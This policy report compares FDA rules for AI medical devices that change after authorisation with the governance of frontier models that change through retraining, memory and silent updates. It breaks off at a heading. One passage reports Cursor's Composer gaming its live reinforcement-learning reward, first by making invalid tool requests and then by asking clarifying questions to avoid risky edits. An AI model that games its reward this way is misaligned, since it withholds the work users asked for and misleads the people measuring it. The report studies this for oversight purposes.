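# Lessons from medical device regulation for governing general AI that keeps learning after release

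## How medical devices and general AI systems change after release

Under United States law, software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease is a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it along with hardware such as pacemakers. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence in Software as a Medical Device* gives examples such as an imaging system that provides diagnostic information on skin cancer and a sensor that estimates the probability of a heart attack. Device regulation developed around products that change little after sale. Software built with machine learning can keep changing because its maker can retrain it on new data and, in principle, it can retrain itself. Since 2019 the FDA has been working out how to authorise products that it expects to change.

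Frontier models pose a related difficulty for the governance of general-purpose AI. These are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and they can be used for many tasks their developers did not specify. They also change after release, in several ways and at very different speeds, and most safety testing happens before any of those changes.

### How a device reaches the market

The FDA sorts devices by risk into Class I (low), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Makers of all devices have basic duties, such as registering the product and reporting adverse events, and the class largely determines what else they must do before selling it. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes three routes to market. Most AI devices have taken the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that the product is "substantially equivalent"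 to one already legally on the market. For a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device with no such equivalent, the maker files a De Novo request. A Class III device needs premarket approval (PMA), which requires clinical evidence. The FDA counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices since 1995, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. As of June 2026, it did not appear to have authorised any device built on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots.

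The FDA does not review some products. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) describes a policy of "enforcement discretion", under which the agency expects no application for certain low-risk tools, such as medication reminders, even if they technically meet the definition of a device.

Much depends on a device's intended use, the medical purpose for which the FDA authorises it. The FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a discussion paper from 2019, describes intended use by two factors. The first is whether the software's output informs a clinical decision, drives it, or is itself the diagnosis or treatment. The second is the healthcare situation, which covers how serious the condition is, which patients have it and who uses the software. Together, these factors place a product in one of four risk categories.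 The same code can move up a category if the maker changes the description of its output from "an aid in diagnosis" to a "definitive diagnosis". Because the purpose is fixed, the maker also knows which patients to test the software on and which errors to test for.

Intended use also matters when a maker wants to change a released product. Extending the product from adults to children changes its intended use. Making it work with another manufacturer's CT scanner changes only the inputs, and retraining it on more mammograms from the same population may change only its accuracy. Under the rules that applied in 2019, though, even an accuracy gain could require another FDA review if it significantly affected performance, and the agency expected many retrainings to need review.

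Up to that point the FDA had typically authorised only locked algorithms, which it defines as those that give the same result each time they receive the same input and do not change with use. Zagoudis (2019) reported that the FDA's commissioner gave two examples: IDx-DR, which detects an eye disease caused by diabetes, and Viz.AI's software, which looks for signs of stroke on CT scans. Only the manufacturer could modify each algorithm, and it had to check every modification by hand.

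An adaptive model changes its own behaviour through a defined learning process. The FDA's discussion paper splits that process into learning, in which the algorithm derives a change from new cases, and updating, in which the new version goes into use. The same scan can therefore produce different answers before and after an update. A maker might want an adaptive model in order to fit the software to one hospital's patients or one physician's preferences. The FDA's glossary gives "adaptive model" as a synonym for continual machine learning and adds the condition that the model must retain what it has already learned, which is hard to achieve.

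These definitions don't quite fit language models, because a chatbot usually picks its words partly at random and can answer the same question differently even when the model hasn't changed. The useful part of the definition for chatbots is whether the model changes with use. Locking a model doesn't guarantee steady performance, because patients, diseases and scanners still change. The FDA's glossary calls this data drift.

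### Four ways a general system changes

A chatbot combines a model with written instructions, tools such as web search, stored notes and ordinary software. The model consists of weights, which are numbers set during training that largely determine its behaviour. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) classifies 48 techniques for altering an existing model, using criteria that include what changes, how long the change lasts and how much of the model it affects. For oversight, four cases cover most of the changes to a deployed system.

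The most familiar kind of change is a new version trained offline. The developer trains new weights, or trains the old ones further, tests the result and replaces the previous version with it. Nobody outside the company has a say, but the new version normally carries a new name, so outsiders know that something changed. In September 2025, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) put the usual interval between named releases at a few months. By late 2026 some gaps were much shorter. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #192* that Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon, although users could not yet try Carbon. New versions can also be worse than their predecessors in some ways. In early December 2026, Mowshowitz judged in *AI #197* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent but a step back in many kinds of usefulness. This is one heavy user's impression,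 and a single headline score hides this sort of regression.

A system can also change without any change to its weights, when someone rewrites the instructions, connects a new tool, or lets the model compute for longer before it answers. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls the resulting improvements "non-model gains". One of its examples is Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. Another is Qwen3-4B, a small open model that matched much stronger reasoning models once researchers gave it a better way of using computation on each answer. Goemans and colleagues concede that most software built on top of frontier models doesn't produce such large gains. They worry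 about the minority that does, because customers and attackers can build it as well as the developer. In autumn 2025, for example, a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate system of its own around Anthropic's Claude Code. Such changes take only as long as editing a text file or writing some code. The model's name stays the same, and the developer may not know what others have built.

A system with persistent memory stores notes or records and carries them from one session to the next, while the model's weights stay fixed. In the FDA's terms the model is locked, but the system as a whole can give a different answer to the same question next week. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from early 2026, describes how Claude keeps information from chats in a separate database and consults it much as it would an attached file. Meta's Muse Wonder models, announced on 12 October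 2026, have a feature called Active Memory that retains details across conversations, according to Mobile Computing Today's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full Frontier AI Models* (2026). The provider designs the store and each user's conversations fill it, so the change can happen within a day and differs from person to person. An outside tester who opens a new account starts with an empty memory, and so never sees the system that a customer of two years is using.

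In the last case, which most resembles an adaptive medical device, the developer updates the weights themselves using deployment data (records of how people use the product). This is continual learning in the strict sense. The company chooses what counts as success and whether to release the result, but users' behaviour sets the direction of the change, and nobody writes down in advance what the model will learn. An update can happen in hours, and if the company keeps the product's name and doesn't announce the change, there is no outward sign of it.

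### Why most released models have kept fixed weights

Continual learning has been rare in large language models mainly because of catastrophic forgetting. A neural network's skills share the same weights, so training on a new task also changes weights that older abilities depend on, and those abilities can collapse. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. Transformer reports that the problem is just as hard to overcome in modern language models, with some evidence that it is worse in larger ones. The human brain seems to avoid it by storing new memories quickly and fairly separately in the hippocampus while the neocortex adjusts slowly. Current language models have no equivalent of the hippocampus.

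The dependable remedy is to retrain on the old and new data together, which is slow and expensive. A cheaper option is to mix a selection of old material into the new training. Another is low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. It works for modest adjustments but poorly for large new skills.

Fixed weights also have advantages. If every piece of user feedback altered the model, hostile users could teach it to produce racist output, and many well-meaning users might gradually weaken its original training. Goemans and colleagues raise the same two possibilities as safety risks, that someone deliberately feeds the model bad data or that further learning accidentally undoes its safety training. There is also an engineering reason to keep the weights fixed. Baseten, which sells infrastructure for running models, explains that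 nearly every technique for serving a model quickly and cheaply assumes that the weights don't change. Baseten has a commercial interest in presenting this as a problem it can solve, but caching, for example, does reuse earlier computations, which become out of date when the weights change.

### Products that already learn from live use

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has published the most detailed accounts of a commercial model retrained on its users' behaviour. Its first case was Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and users accept or reject each suggestion, which gives the company a large amount of feedback.

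The company uses reinforcement learning, assigning a numerical reward to each action and adjusting the weights so that actions with high rewards become more likely. In Jain's simplified version, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and zero for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so a model trained on this reward should show nothing when the chance of acceptance is lower than that.

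Training requires data from the current version of the model. Once an update changes the weights, earlier acceptances and rejections come from a different model, and the company has to deploy the new version to collect more. Frequent release is therefore part of the training method. In September 2025, one cycle took between an hour and a half and two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Because the reward is based on acceptance, these figures show that the optimisation worked, but they don't measure whether the code got better.

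In March 2026 the company reported a more ambitious use of the same idea in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. The company applied it to Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands for programmers. Each cycle collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from live interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights and tests the new version for regressions. If the results are good, the new version goes live. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, the retrained model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response times fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, without error margins.

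The same account describes two occasions on which training went wrong. At first the company discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool. Invalid requests therefore carried no penalty, and the model learned to make them on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, because part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, the model drifted towards asking clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, since it could not be penalised for code it never wrote. Without intervention, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Jackson and colleagues say they caught this through monitoring, and they then changed the reward. They also argue that such tricks are harder to sustain with real users than on a simulated benchmark, because people who want working code complain when they don't get it. That is plausible for faults that users notice, but less so for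 behaviour that users like or never see.

Composer is a specialised product, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* (2026) places a later version, Composer 2.5, close to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at software engineering. Other companies want to sell the technique more widely. The start-up Trajectory retrains its customers' models weekly, MediaPost reports, and aims for hourly updates or even one after each interaction. Its customers include Harvey and Rogo, which according to Inc. Russia use the platform to train models on contract analysis and company valuation. Trajectory's founders stress that people stay in control of the training, but it is unclear how much control a person could exercise over updates made after each interaction. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations. If it released them, there would be no single current version to test.

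### Where continual learning stood at the end of 2026

Researchers disagree about whether frontier models need to update their weights after release. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel presents the sceptical argument, which he goes on to reject. A new employee may take six months to become useful, but a model that could hold six months of work in its context window (the text it can take into account at one time) would learn the job without any change to its weights. On this view, longer context windows and more training will make weight updates after release unnecessary.

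Patel doubts it for several reasons. Models tend to get worse as the context grows, and he quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explaining that a model trained on short contexts may perform worse on long ones. A store of raw experience also grows with every lesson, whereas learning in the weights compresses experience and, he argues, therefore generalises better. Some skills are also hard to practise before release. A developer can run a thousand copies of a model on the same programming task, but not on the same court case or election campaign, so the relevant experience exists only in deployment. He estimates that 30–50% of a laboratory's computing goes to serving users, and almost none of that activity currently improves the model.

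The predictions that Transformer collected differ. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle. Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" during 2026. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thought that scaling existing systems would produce something indistinguishable from continual learning. Mowshowitz thought that models at roughly their present level would transform the world even without it.

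Douglas's forecast had not clearly come true by early December 2026. No large laboratory appears to have announced a flagship model whose weights change as people use it, and companies still released that autumn's new models as named versions. Cursor's products show that a company can update a capable model's weights every few hours and keep it working. The harder part is preserving older abilities through months of such updates, and neither of Cursor's accounts reports whether they survive.

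Some designs update only part of the system during use. Google's Titans architecture adds a small memory module to a larger model. The module updates its own weights whenever it receives surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. Work on further training is also advancing. In November 2026 Inc. Russia described Synapse, a method from the Georgia Institute of Technology that teaches an existing model about recent events using practice articles and questions written by another model. The researchers tested it on invented events from the years 2030 to 2035, so no model could have seen the answers before. Llama 3.1 answered 73.67% of the questions correctly after training with Synapse, compared with 63.32% with one of the best rival methods. Looking facts up in a database still worked better for exact figures such as wind speeds, and the team has not yet tried Synapse as a continuous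 update system.

Some recent work has an AI system edit a model's weights directly instead of training it. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* describes a blog post of 2 November 2026 in which Rikiya Takehi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his collaborators report having GPT-6 Astra edit a much smaller model. The edit changed 0.016% of the weights and raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). Astra was repairing a known fault, which helps to explain the size of the jump. Two weeks later, a group led from the University of Illinois reported that an open model had edited its own weights. In eight sessions it submitted three edits and withdrew five, and the best edit raised accuracy on unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. As of 26 November,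 nobody had replicated this result. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and the three smaller models in the study either made no edit or damaged themselves. The researchers ask that a person approve every model made this way.

These results are too small to support many conclusions about frontier models, but they are relevant to how a regulator might define a significant change. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI use a threshold of one-third of the original training computation. Afdideh and colleagues report the objection that some techniques alter behaviour substantially with almost no computation. A regulator relying on such a threshold would miss an edit to 0.016% of the weights.

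### What a test result covers

According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA's scheme evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged afterwards. If the maker wants to change it, the usual route is another submission or, more recently, a change plan that the FDA authorises in advance. Frontier AI developers have similarly built their own safety frameworks around assessment before release, and Goemans and colleagues warn that a model which passed could later drift into unsafe behaviour. General AI could also change much faster than devices do. A model updated every five hours could go through more than 1,700 versions in a year, not counting changes to its instructions, tools and memory. In both fields, the regulator has to decide how much of a test result still holds after the system changes.

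## Fixed versions and knowing which system was tested

Suppose a hospital reports that stroke-detection software missed a clot. If the maker knows which version analyzed the scan, it can look up the tests that version passed, check whether the label disclosed the weakness, and search for similar complaints. If the fault is real, it can recall every copy. These steps all require fixed versions, meaning that the code and weights get a new version number whenever they change.

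A change plan is a document, authorised along with a device, that lists future changes and how the maker will test them. It makes versions harder to track because it lets the maker release ones that the FDA has never reviewed individually. The FDA's 2023 draft guidance on these plans had no section on version control. Al-Faruque (2024) reported in *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control* that the agency added one to the final text.

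### How the FDA keeps track of versions

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that the maker put its change control plan in a separate section of the marketing submission, with a title and a version number. The agency expects to discuss the wording with the maker. Once they agree, the maker sends a clean final copy, and the FDA cites its title and version number in the letter authorising the device. If they can't agree, the FDA may still authorise the device once the maker withdraws the plan. Anyone who later wants to know whether the plan allowed a change therefore has one document to consult.

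In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, a webinar on the guidance, FDA officials Paulsen, Jacobs and Adebowale (2025) explained that a plan also applies only to the version of the device with which the agency authorised it. To alter the plan, the maker generally has to file a new marketing submission, which should summarise the changes already made to the device. The FDA doesn't intend to review those changes again, but it needs to know what the device is like now.

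The originally authorised version remains the reference version, and the maker compares each update with both it and the latest release. If another company seeking 510(k) clearance bases its case on a device with a change plan, the law requires it to compare its product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. It can use an updated version for this comparison only after the FDA has cleared that version in a later submission. This prevents a device that has gradually changed under its own plan from setting the standard for the next company's product.

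The FDA recommends that a device's label state that it uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, and that updates may change its performance, its inputs or how people should use it. As the maker releases changes, it should add a description of each one, the data behind it and a summary of how the device now performs. It should also explain how users will hear about changes, such as through a version history. Most of this is advice, although the FDA can require labelling that users need for safe use. However, if a device must carry a unique device identifier (the code on the label that distinguishes one product from another), each new version legally needs a new one.

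In an appendix, the FDA asks makers to consider whether users will see the version number when they look at a result, and how the company will track adverse events for different updates. It also asks whether a company that can run old patient data through the new model will do so, and whether it will tell users when the results differ in a clinically meaningful way. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) lists labelling and quality-system obligations among the guidance's contents.

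A version number is still only a claim by the maker. The FDA can rely on it because the law requires companies to document their changes, and because a device can be "misbranded" if its label claims a change the maker hasn't made. Selling a misbranded device is illegal, and the agency can respond with seizure or an injunction.

### Names that stay the same while the model changes

The nearest equivalent in general AI is a dated snapshot, a fixed copy of a model that business customers can request by its full name through the developer's API (the connection that lets other software use the model). Most providers also offer an alias, a shorter name that they can redirect to a newer snapshot. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" has been available since May 2024, and the company's release notes recorded ten releases under that name over 19 months. A customer who used the alias from the start would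 have used several different models without changing any code.

This example comes from *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), the most detailed study of the problem so far. The paper defines a silent update as a change that materially affects how a deployed system behaves towards users and that the provider doesn't publicly disclose. Many such changes leave the weights alone. A provider can rewrite the instructions, adjust the classifiers that block dangerous requests, or change the routing that decides which of several models answers a question. Customers can't tell any of this from a snapshot name. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, switches on content filters by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have, so the same GPT-5 model behaves differently depending on where a customer buys it. Hosts may also store weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, which can affect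 the answers. Together AI publishes the precision it uses for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but Groq, which serves the same model, does not.

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that sell access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts that serve other companies' models. They wrote 29 questions about topics such as version names, change logs, retirement policies and safety evaluations, and fixed the scoring rules before they began. Most questions are worth zero or one point, and a few numerical ones are worth up to three, for a maximum of 37. One person did the scoring from public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access, and linked each score to a quoted passage. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores. Where every company scored zero, the researchers searched for counterexamples.

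The nine companies averaged 16.4 points, or 44.4%. OpenAI had the most points with 23 and Meta the fewest with 8. Cohere scored 22, but its percentage was slightly higher than OpenAI's because it has no comparable consumer chatbot and two questions didn't apply to it. Six of the seven hosts met three of the four criteria written for them, and the seventh, Fireworks AI, met two. The individual questions are more informative than the totals.

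| What Abraham and Bucknall looked for | Companies |
|---|---|
| Dated or otherwise versioned model names | 9 of 9 |
| A public change log | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 of 9 |
| A documented way to stay on one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Change logs that describe new behaviour in existing models | 3 or 4 of 9 (the paper gives both figures) |
| Terms of service that permit independent benchmarking | 3 of 9 |
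| Change logs that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way for outsiders to verify that the model in service is the one tested | 0 of 9 |
| A usage policy for a specific model version | 0 of 9 |
| Disclosure of which snapshot runs the consumer chatbot | 0 of 7 |

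Most of these companies test their models seriously and publish the results, but it is hard to match a result to a product. In its safety report on GPT-5, OpenAI calls the tested systems "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while its API offers snapshots with names such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". An auditor can't tell from the report which snapshot produced the figures. Anthropic came closest to making this clear. It states that it evaluated the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, although some of its dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards.

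The zero for verification reflects a strict standard. An Anthropic customer can match the name that the API returns with the name in the safety report, but can't check whether the weights, instructions and filters behind that name are the ones Anthropic tested. Device makers don't offer such proof either, but they face legal penalties if their labels are false. One technical remedy is a content hash, a short code computed from a set of files that changes if the files do. The host Replicate identifies each deployment this way. A developer could publish a hash covering its weights, instructions and filter settings without revealing them. Outsiders would still have to trust that the company runs the files it hashed, unless an inspector could check.

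Abraham and Bucknall measured disclosure and caution that a low score isn't evidence of misconduct. They didn't measure how often silent updates happen or how much these updates change behaviour. Because there was only one scorer, a difference of two or three points between companies means little. The scores of zero are more reliable because the researchers tried to disprove them. The evidence dates from around May 2026, and practices may have changed since.

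Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague terms such as "material change" with three kinds of trigger. If an update moves a capability score past a set threshold, significantly changes what the model refuses, or introduces a new dangerous capability, the provider has to repeat the full safety evaluation. If the model's answers to a large fixed set of prompts drift too far, the provider has to update its documentation. If the provider edits a component such as the instructions, a classifier or the routing, it has to log and disclose the edit within a fixed period. The disclosure rule would be the easiest to enforce, since a company knows when it has edited a file, and it covers the changes that version names miss. The other two rules depend on thresholds that Abraham and Bucknall offer only as illustrations, and they acknowledge that companies could tune their models to the fixed prompts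 while behaviour drifts elsewhere. If a provider measures drift only from the previous release, a hundred small updates could each pass while adding up to a large change. Comparing every update with the original version, as the FDA does, would catch this.

They pair the triggers with a legal safe harbour for researchers who test models in good faith, because six of the nine companies have terms that forbid benchmarking or could plausibly be read as forbidding it. Cohere, which did well on transparency, bans benchmarking outright. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause about competing products, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

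### What users stop knowing after an update

Even with full disclosure, users would still face the problem of update opacity: a model gives a different output for the same input after an update, and even an expert user can't say why. Hatherley introduced the idea a year before Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) developed it in *Update Opacity*. It differs from ordinary opacity in that the user can't explain the change between two outputs, rather than a single output.

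People learn how to use a tool by experience, and an update can make what they learned wrong. A nurse might discover over several months that a monitor's warnings about one group of patients are usually false alarms. If an update fixes the false alarms, her habit of discounting the warnings becomes dangerous, and she can't tell from the next warning that anything has changed. Ferrario and Hatherley argue that an update can in this way remove the justification for someone's trust without their noticing, even if the new version is more accurate.

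Ferrario and Hatherley describe several ways the necessary information can fail to reach a user. The maker may never have recorded it, or it may be in technical files that a clinician has no time to open during acute care. A clinician who does read it may find it too abstract or detailed to act on. A version history of the kind the FDA recommends addresses the missing record but helps much less when a reader is short of time. Announcing every change would make the important ones easy to miss, and stopping updates would let the model's performance decline as its surroundings change. They therefore propose thresholds, so that users hear about a change when it is large enough to affect how they should rely on the system, with different information for different roles. They also discuss designing updates to preserve the behaviour users depend on.

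Thresholds for notifying users of a change suit a medical device because its maker knows what users rely on. A company can warn paediatricians that sensitivity in children has fallen by two percentage points. The developer of a general model doesn't know everything its users rely on. A slightly warmer tone might be irrelevant to a programmer but important to someone who uses the chatbot for emotional support. Customers also can't easily detect an update themselves, because a chatbot's answers vary even without one. They would have to repeat many prompts and analyse the results statistically, which few will attempt.

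### As many systems as users

A system can change over time, and Ferrario and Hatherley note in passing that its copies can also differ from one another at the same moment, when sites feed them different data or update them on different schedules. The FDA calls a change global if it is identical in every copy and local if it depends on the hospital or the individual patient. In its change plan, a maker should state which kind it intends and, for local changes, which local conditions justify them. The label should reflect the version available to the user, including any site-specific modifications.

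In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company makes software that recommends ventilator settings. It wants to retrain the model for patients with a particular condition, for whom it previously lacked data, and to optimise the result for individual sites. It collects the new data, retrains the model and checks the recommendations against patient outcomes and adverse events, using the plan's acceptance criteria. It then installs the update only at the sites concerned and revises the label to explain how the model accounts for local experience. If the company has to judge the results by a different reference standard from the one in the plan, the plan no longer covers the update and the company needs to make a new submission.

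Several versions are now in use, but the arrangement works because there are few enough to manage. Every copy still does the same job, the same criteria apply at every site, and the company deliberately makes and tests each variant.

A general assistant with persistent memory lacks all of these features. The provider tests the weights and its own settings (instructions, filters and tools), usually with the memory empty or filled with invented material. A year later, 100 million users may have filled 100 million different memories. The tested version is only the starting point these systems share, and nobody has tested the systems that resulted. If the provider also trains a small set of extra weights for each user, the model differs from person to person too.

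How much this matters depends on how far memory or personal training can change the assistant's behaviour. A note that someone prefers metric units is harmless, but months of conversation in which a user persuades the assistant that ordinary cautions don't apply to him could have a larger effect.

### Three ways to restore an identifiable system

One option is to freeze the weights and log the memory. The provider numbers every change to its settings and records what each user's memory contained at each point. If someone complains about an answer, investigators can reassemble the system that produced it. Abraham and Bucknall point out that fixing the random element in a model's output doesn't help if the provider has since replaced the snapshot, so the provider would also have to archive old models after retiring them. It could also save the small file of additions that holds each user's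 personal weights.

The log restores much of a device version's usefulness in tracing a complaint to the system that failed, but it reduces privacy because it contains whatever people told the assistant. A user who deletes a memory may reasonably expect it to be gone, yet deleting it destroys part of the evidence. The log also provides no evidence in advance that the system is safe. And if the shared weights have to stay frozen, the developer gives up continual learning in the strict sense.

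Another reply is to test the learning procedure instead of the product. A regulator would examine the rules that set what data the system learns from, what counts as success, and how far the system can change. The procedure has its own version number, so the regulator again has a single object to authorise. Device regulation already does part of this. Paulsen and colleagues describe a change plan that covers both what the maker intends the algorithm to become and how it will learn. Before release, a developer could run the procedure on thousands of simulated users, some of them hostile, and test the systems that result.

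An approved procedure can narrow the range of likely outcomes, but it can't replace testing them, because the outcome depends on experience that nobody has yet seen. Cursor, for instance, caught Composer's habit of asking questions to avoid risky edits only after live training had begun. Simulated users would have revealed the problem only if they had created the same incentive. Even under a plan the FDA has authorised, the maker must test each resulting change and may not release one that misses its acceptance criteria.

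That leaves testing a random sample of the adapted copies. The tester would use duplicates, since questioning a live copy would add the test to its memory. Sampling works well for finding common faults. If a fraction *p* of copies has a fault that the test reliably detects, the chance that a random sample of *n* copies includes no copies with the fault is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* of roughly 3/*n*. A tester who examines 3,000 copies without finding the fault can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in a thousand copies has it.

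Among 100 million users, however, one in a thousand is 100,000 people. The maker of a ventilator model used at a dozen hospitals can test every variant, but the worst copies of a general assistant may be the few that users have deliberately corrupted, and a random sample will probably miss them. A tester can improve the odds of finding them by choosing more accounts with long histories or unusual activity, although this requires the provider's cooperation and some access to private data. The copies also keep changing after the test, so the sampling needs to be repeated.

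Sampling is still the only one of these methods that examines the systems ordinary users have. If it showed that the AI refused dangerous requests less often on year-old accounts than on new ones, a regulator would know that the original safety result no longer described the product most people were using.

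## How device makers get future changes approved in advance

A change plan lists the future updates that a device maker wants approved in advance. The FDA reviews the plan while assessing the original device, and if the agency agrees, the maker can later build, test and release those updates without applying again.

### From discussion paper to statute

The FDA proposed change plans in an April 2019 discussion paper. It asked the public 18 questions in the paper and received a large response, according to the agency's own account, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduced in *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024). In January 2021 the FDA published an action plan in which it committed to developing the idea.

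Congress gave change plans a statutory basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A maker normally has to file a new 510(k), or a supplement to its premarket approval, before making a significant change. Section 515C removes that duty if the change is consistent with a plan that the FDA has cleared or approved. The device must stay within its intended use. According to FDA webinar slides, it must also be safe and effective without any of the planned changes. A company therefore can't get an inadequate device onto the market by promising to fix it later. The FDA can also set conditions, such as performance requirements for the updates or a duty to notify if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan.

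Section 515C applies to every kind of device, with or without AI. In the webinar transcript *Final Guidance* (FDA, 2025), the agency's Kathryn Drzewiecki explained that the section is "self-executing", so makers of any device could submit a plan straight away, even though the guidance for devices without AI was still a draft. The section doesn't mention De Novo requests, but the FDA believes it can authorise plans for devices reviewed through those requests under the De Novo provision itself.

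The FDA published its guidance for AI devices as a draft in April 2023 and in final form in December 2024, then reissued it on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review. The current edition keeps the structure of the 2024 text, judging by the FDA's description and the fuller summary by Brown and Szewczyk. A plan still has three parts, and the guidance still includes six hypothetical examples and a flowchart for deciding whether an update needs review.

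Most of the guidance is advice. A company can go without a change plan and file a submission for each significant change instead. But once the FDA authorises a plan, the agency treats it as a technological characteristic of the device, comparable to a physical component. A company that departs from the plan may no longer be selling the product that the FDA authorised.

### The changes a plan can list

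A plan begins with a description of modifications, which lists each planned change and how the device should perform afterwards. The list defines the change envelope, the range of changes the maker can release without new review. The list includes only changes that would otherwise need a marketing submission, since companies can already make smaller changes and record them in their own files. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, and it expects a reason for altering each part of the software.

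The simplest changes to include are retraining the model to be more accurate on the same patient population and supporting another manufacturer's scanner or an updated operating system. Within limits, a maker can also plan to add an input to the model, such as the patient's age. The FDA also accepts some changes in how people use a device. For example, a company that lacks data on one group of patients might plan to extend its performance claims to that group once it has collected enough.

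By law, all of this has to happen within the device's intended use. The FDA also sets a narrower limit by policy, generally expecting an updated device to keep the same indications for use, meaning the conditions and patients for which the maker recommends it. The agency reasons that it would struggle to judge in advance whether a device would remain safe and effective under most new indications. It makes an exception for some small changes, such as naming another piece of equipment that works with the device. The FDA also considers risk, so it may accept a change for one product and reject it for another.

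The maker has to state how often it expects to update the device. The FDA's range runs from once a year or less, which it describes as "primarily 'locked'", to continuous adaptation during use. The maker should also state whether a person or the software will implement each change.

### The method for each change

The modification protocol sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change on the list. It is meant to make the company produce the information it would otherwise have sent to the FDA and keep it in its records. The agency therefore expects roughly the same evidence for an update as before, but nobody outside the company examines it before release.

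One of the FDA's hypothetical devices is software for intensive-care units that analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms.

The protocol begins with data management. The FDA distinguishes training data, which set the model's weights, from tuning data, which help developers choose among a few candidate models, and test data, which measure how well the finished model works. Developers must not have access to the test data while they build the update, and the test data should generally come from different hospitals. For the monitor, the company would also need a reference standard, the best available method of determining whether each patient was unstable. If that standard relies on clinicians' judgement, the FDA wants to know how many clinicians took part,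 their qualifications and how they resolved disagreements. The agency also asks how the company will replace outdated records with newer ones and prevent anyone from maliciously adding or deleting data.

The next component, retraining, covers what the company may change and when. The company might adjust some of the model's weights, or it might redesign the network by adding layers, which it has to justify. The FDA asks what will trigger retraining. A company could retrain at fixed intervals, after collecting a certain amount of new data, or when it notices that incoming data have drifted from the data it used before. It should also explain how it will prevent overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training examples that don't hold for other patients.

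The performance evaluation component determines whether the company can release the update. The company specifies its study design, measurements, statistical tests and acceptance criteria in advance. It has to check both the intended improvement and the aspects of performance that should not have changed. The monitor's plan requires a significant reduction in false alarms, with sensitivity (the share of unstable patients the monitor detects) staying within a set margin of the original device's. Without the sensitivity requirement, the company could reduce false alarms by making the monitor less likely to sound, and the monitor would miss more patients in danger.

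The final component, update procedures, covers how an approved update reaches hospitals. The device might install it automatically while idle, or a technician might install it by hand. The FDA asks whether users can read the new labelling first and whether they can decline the update. For reusable equipment, it also asks how the company will check that critical functions such as alarms still work afterwards. Companies also describe their cybersecurity checks, how they will monitor the device in use, and whether they have criteria for rolling the update back.

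A plan with several changes can become hard to follow, so the FDA suggests a table that links each change to its method in each of the four components. In the agency's sample table, three changes share one update procedure, but each has its own retraining method and performance tests. A reviewer can use such a table to spot a change that has no test.

### How the changes affect each other

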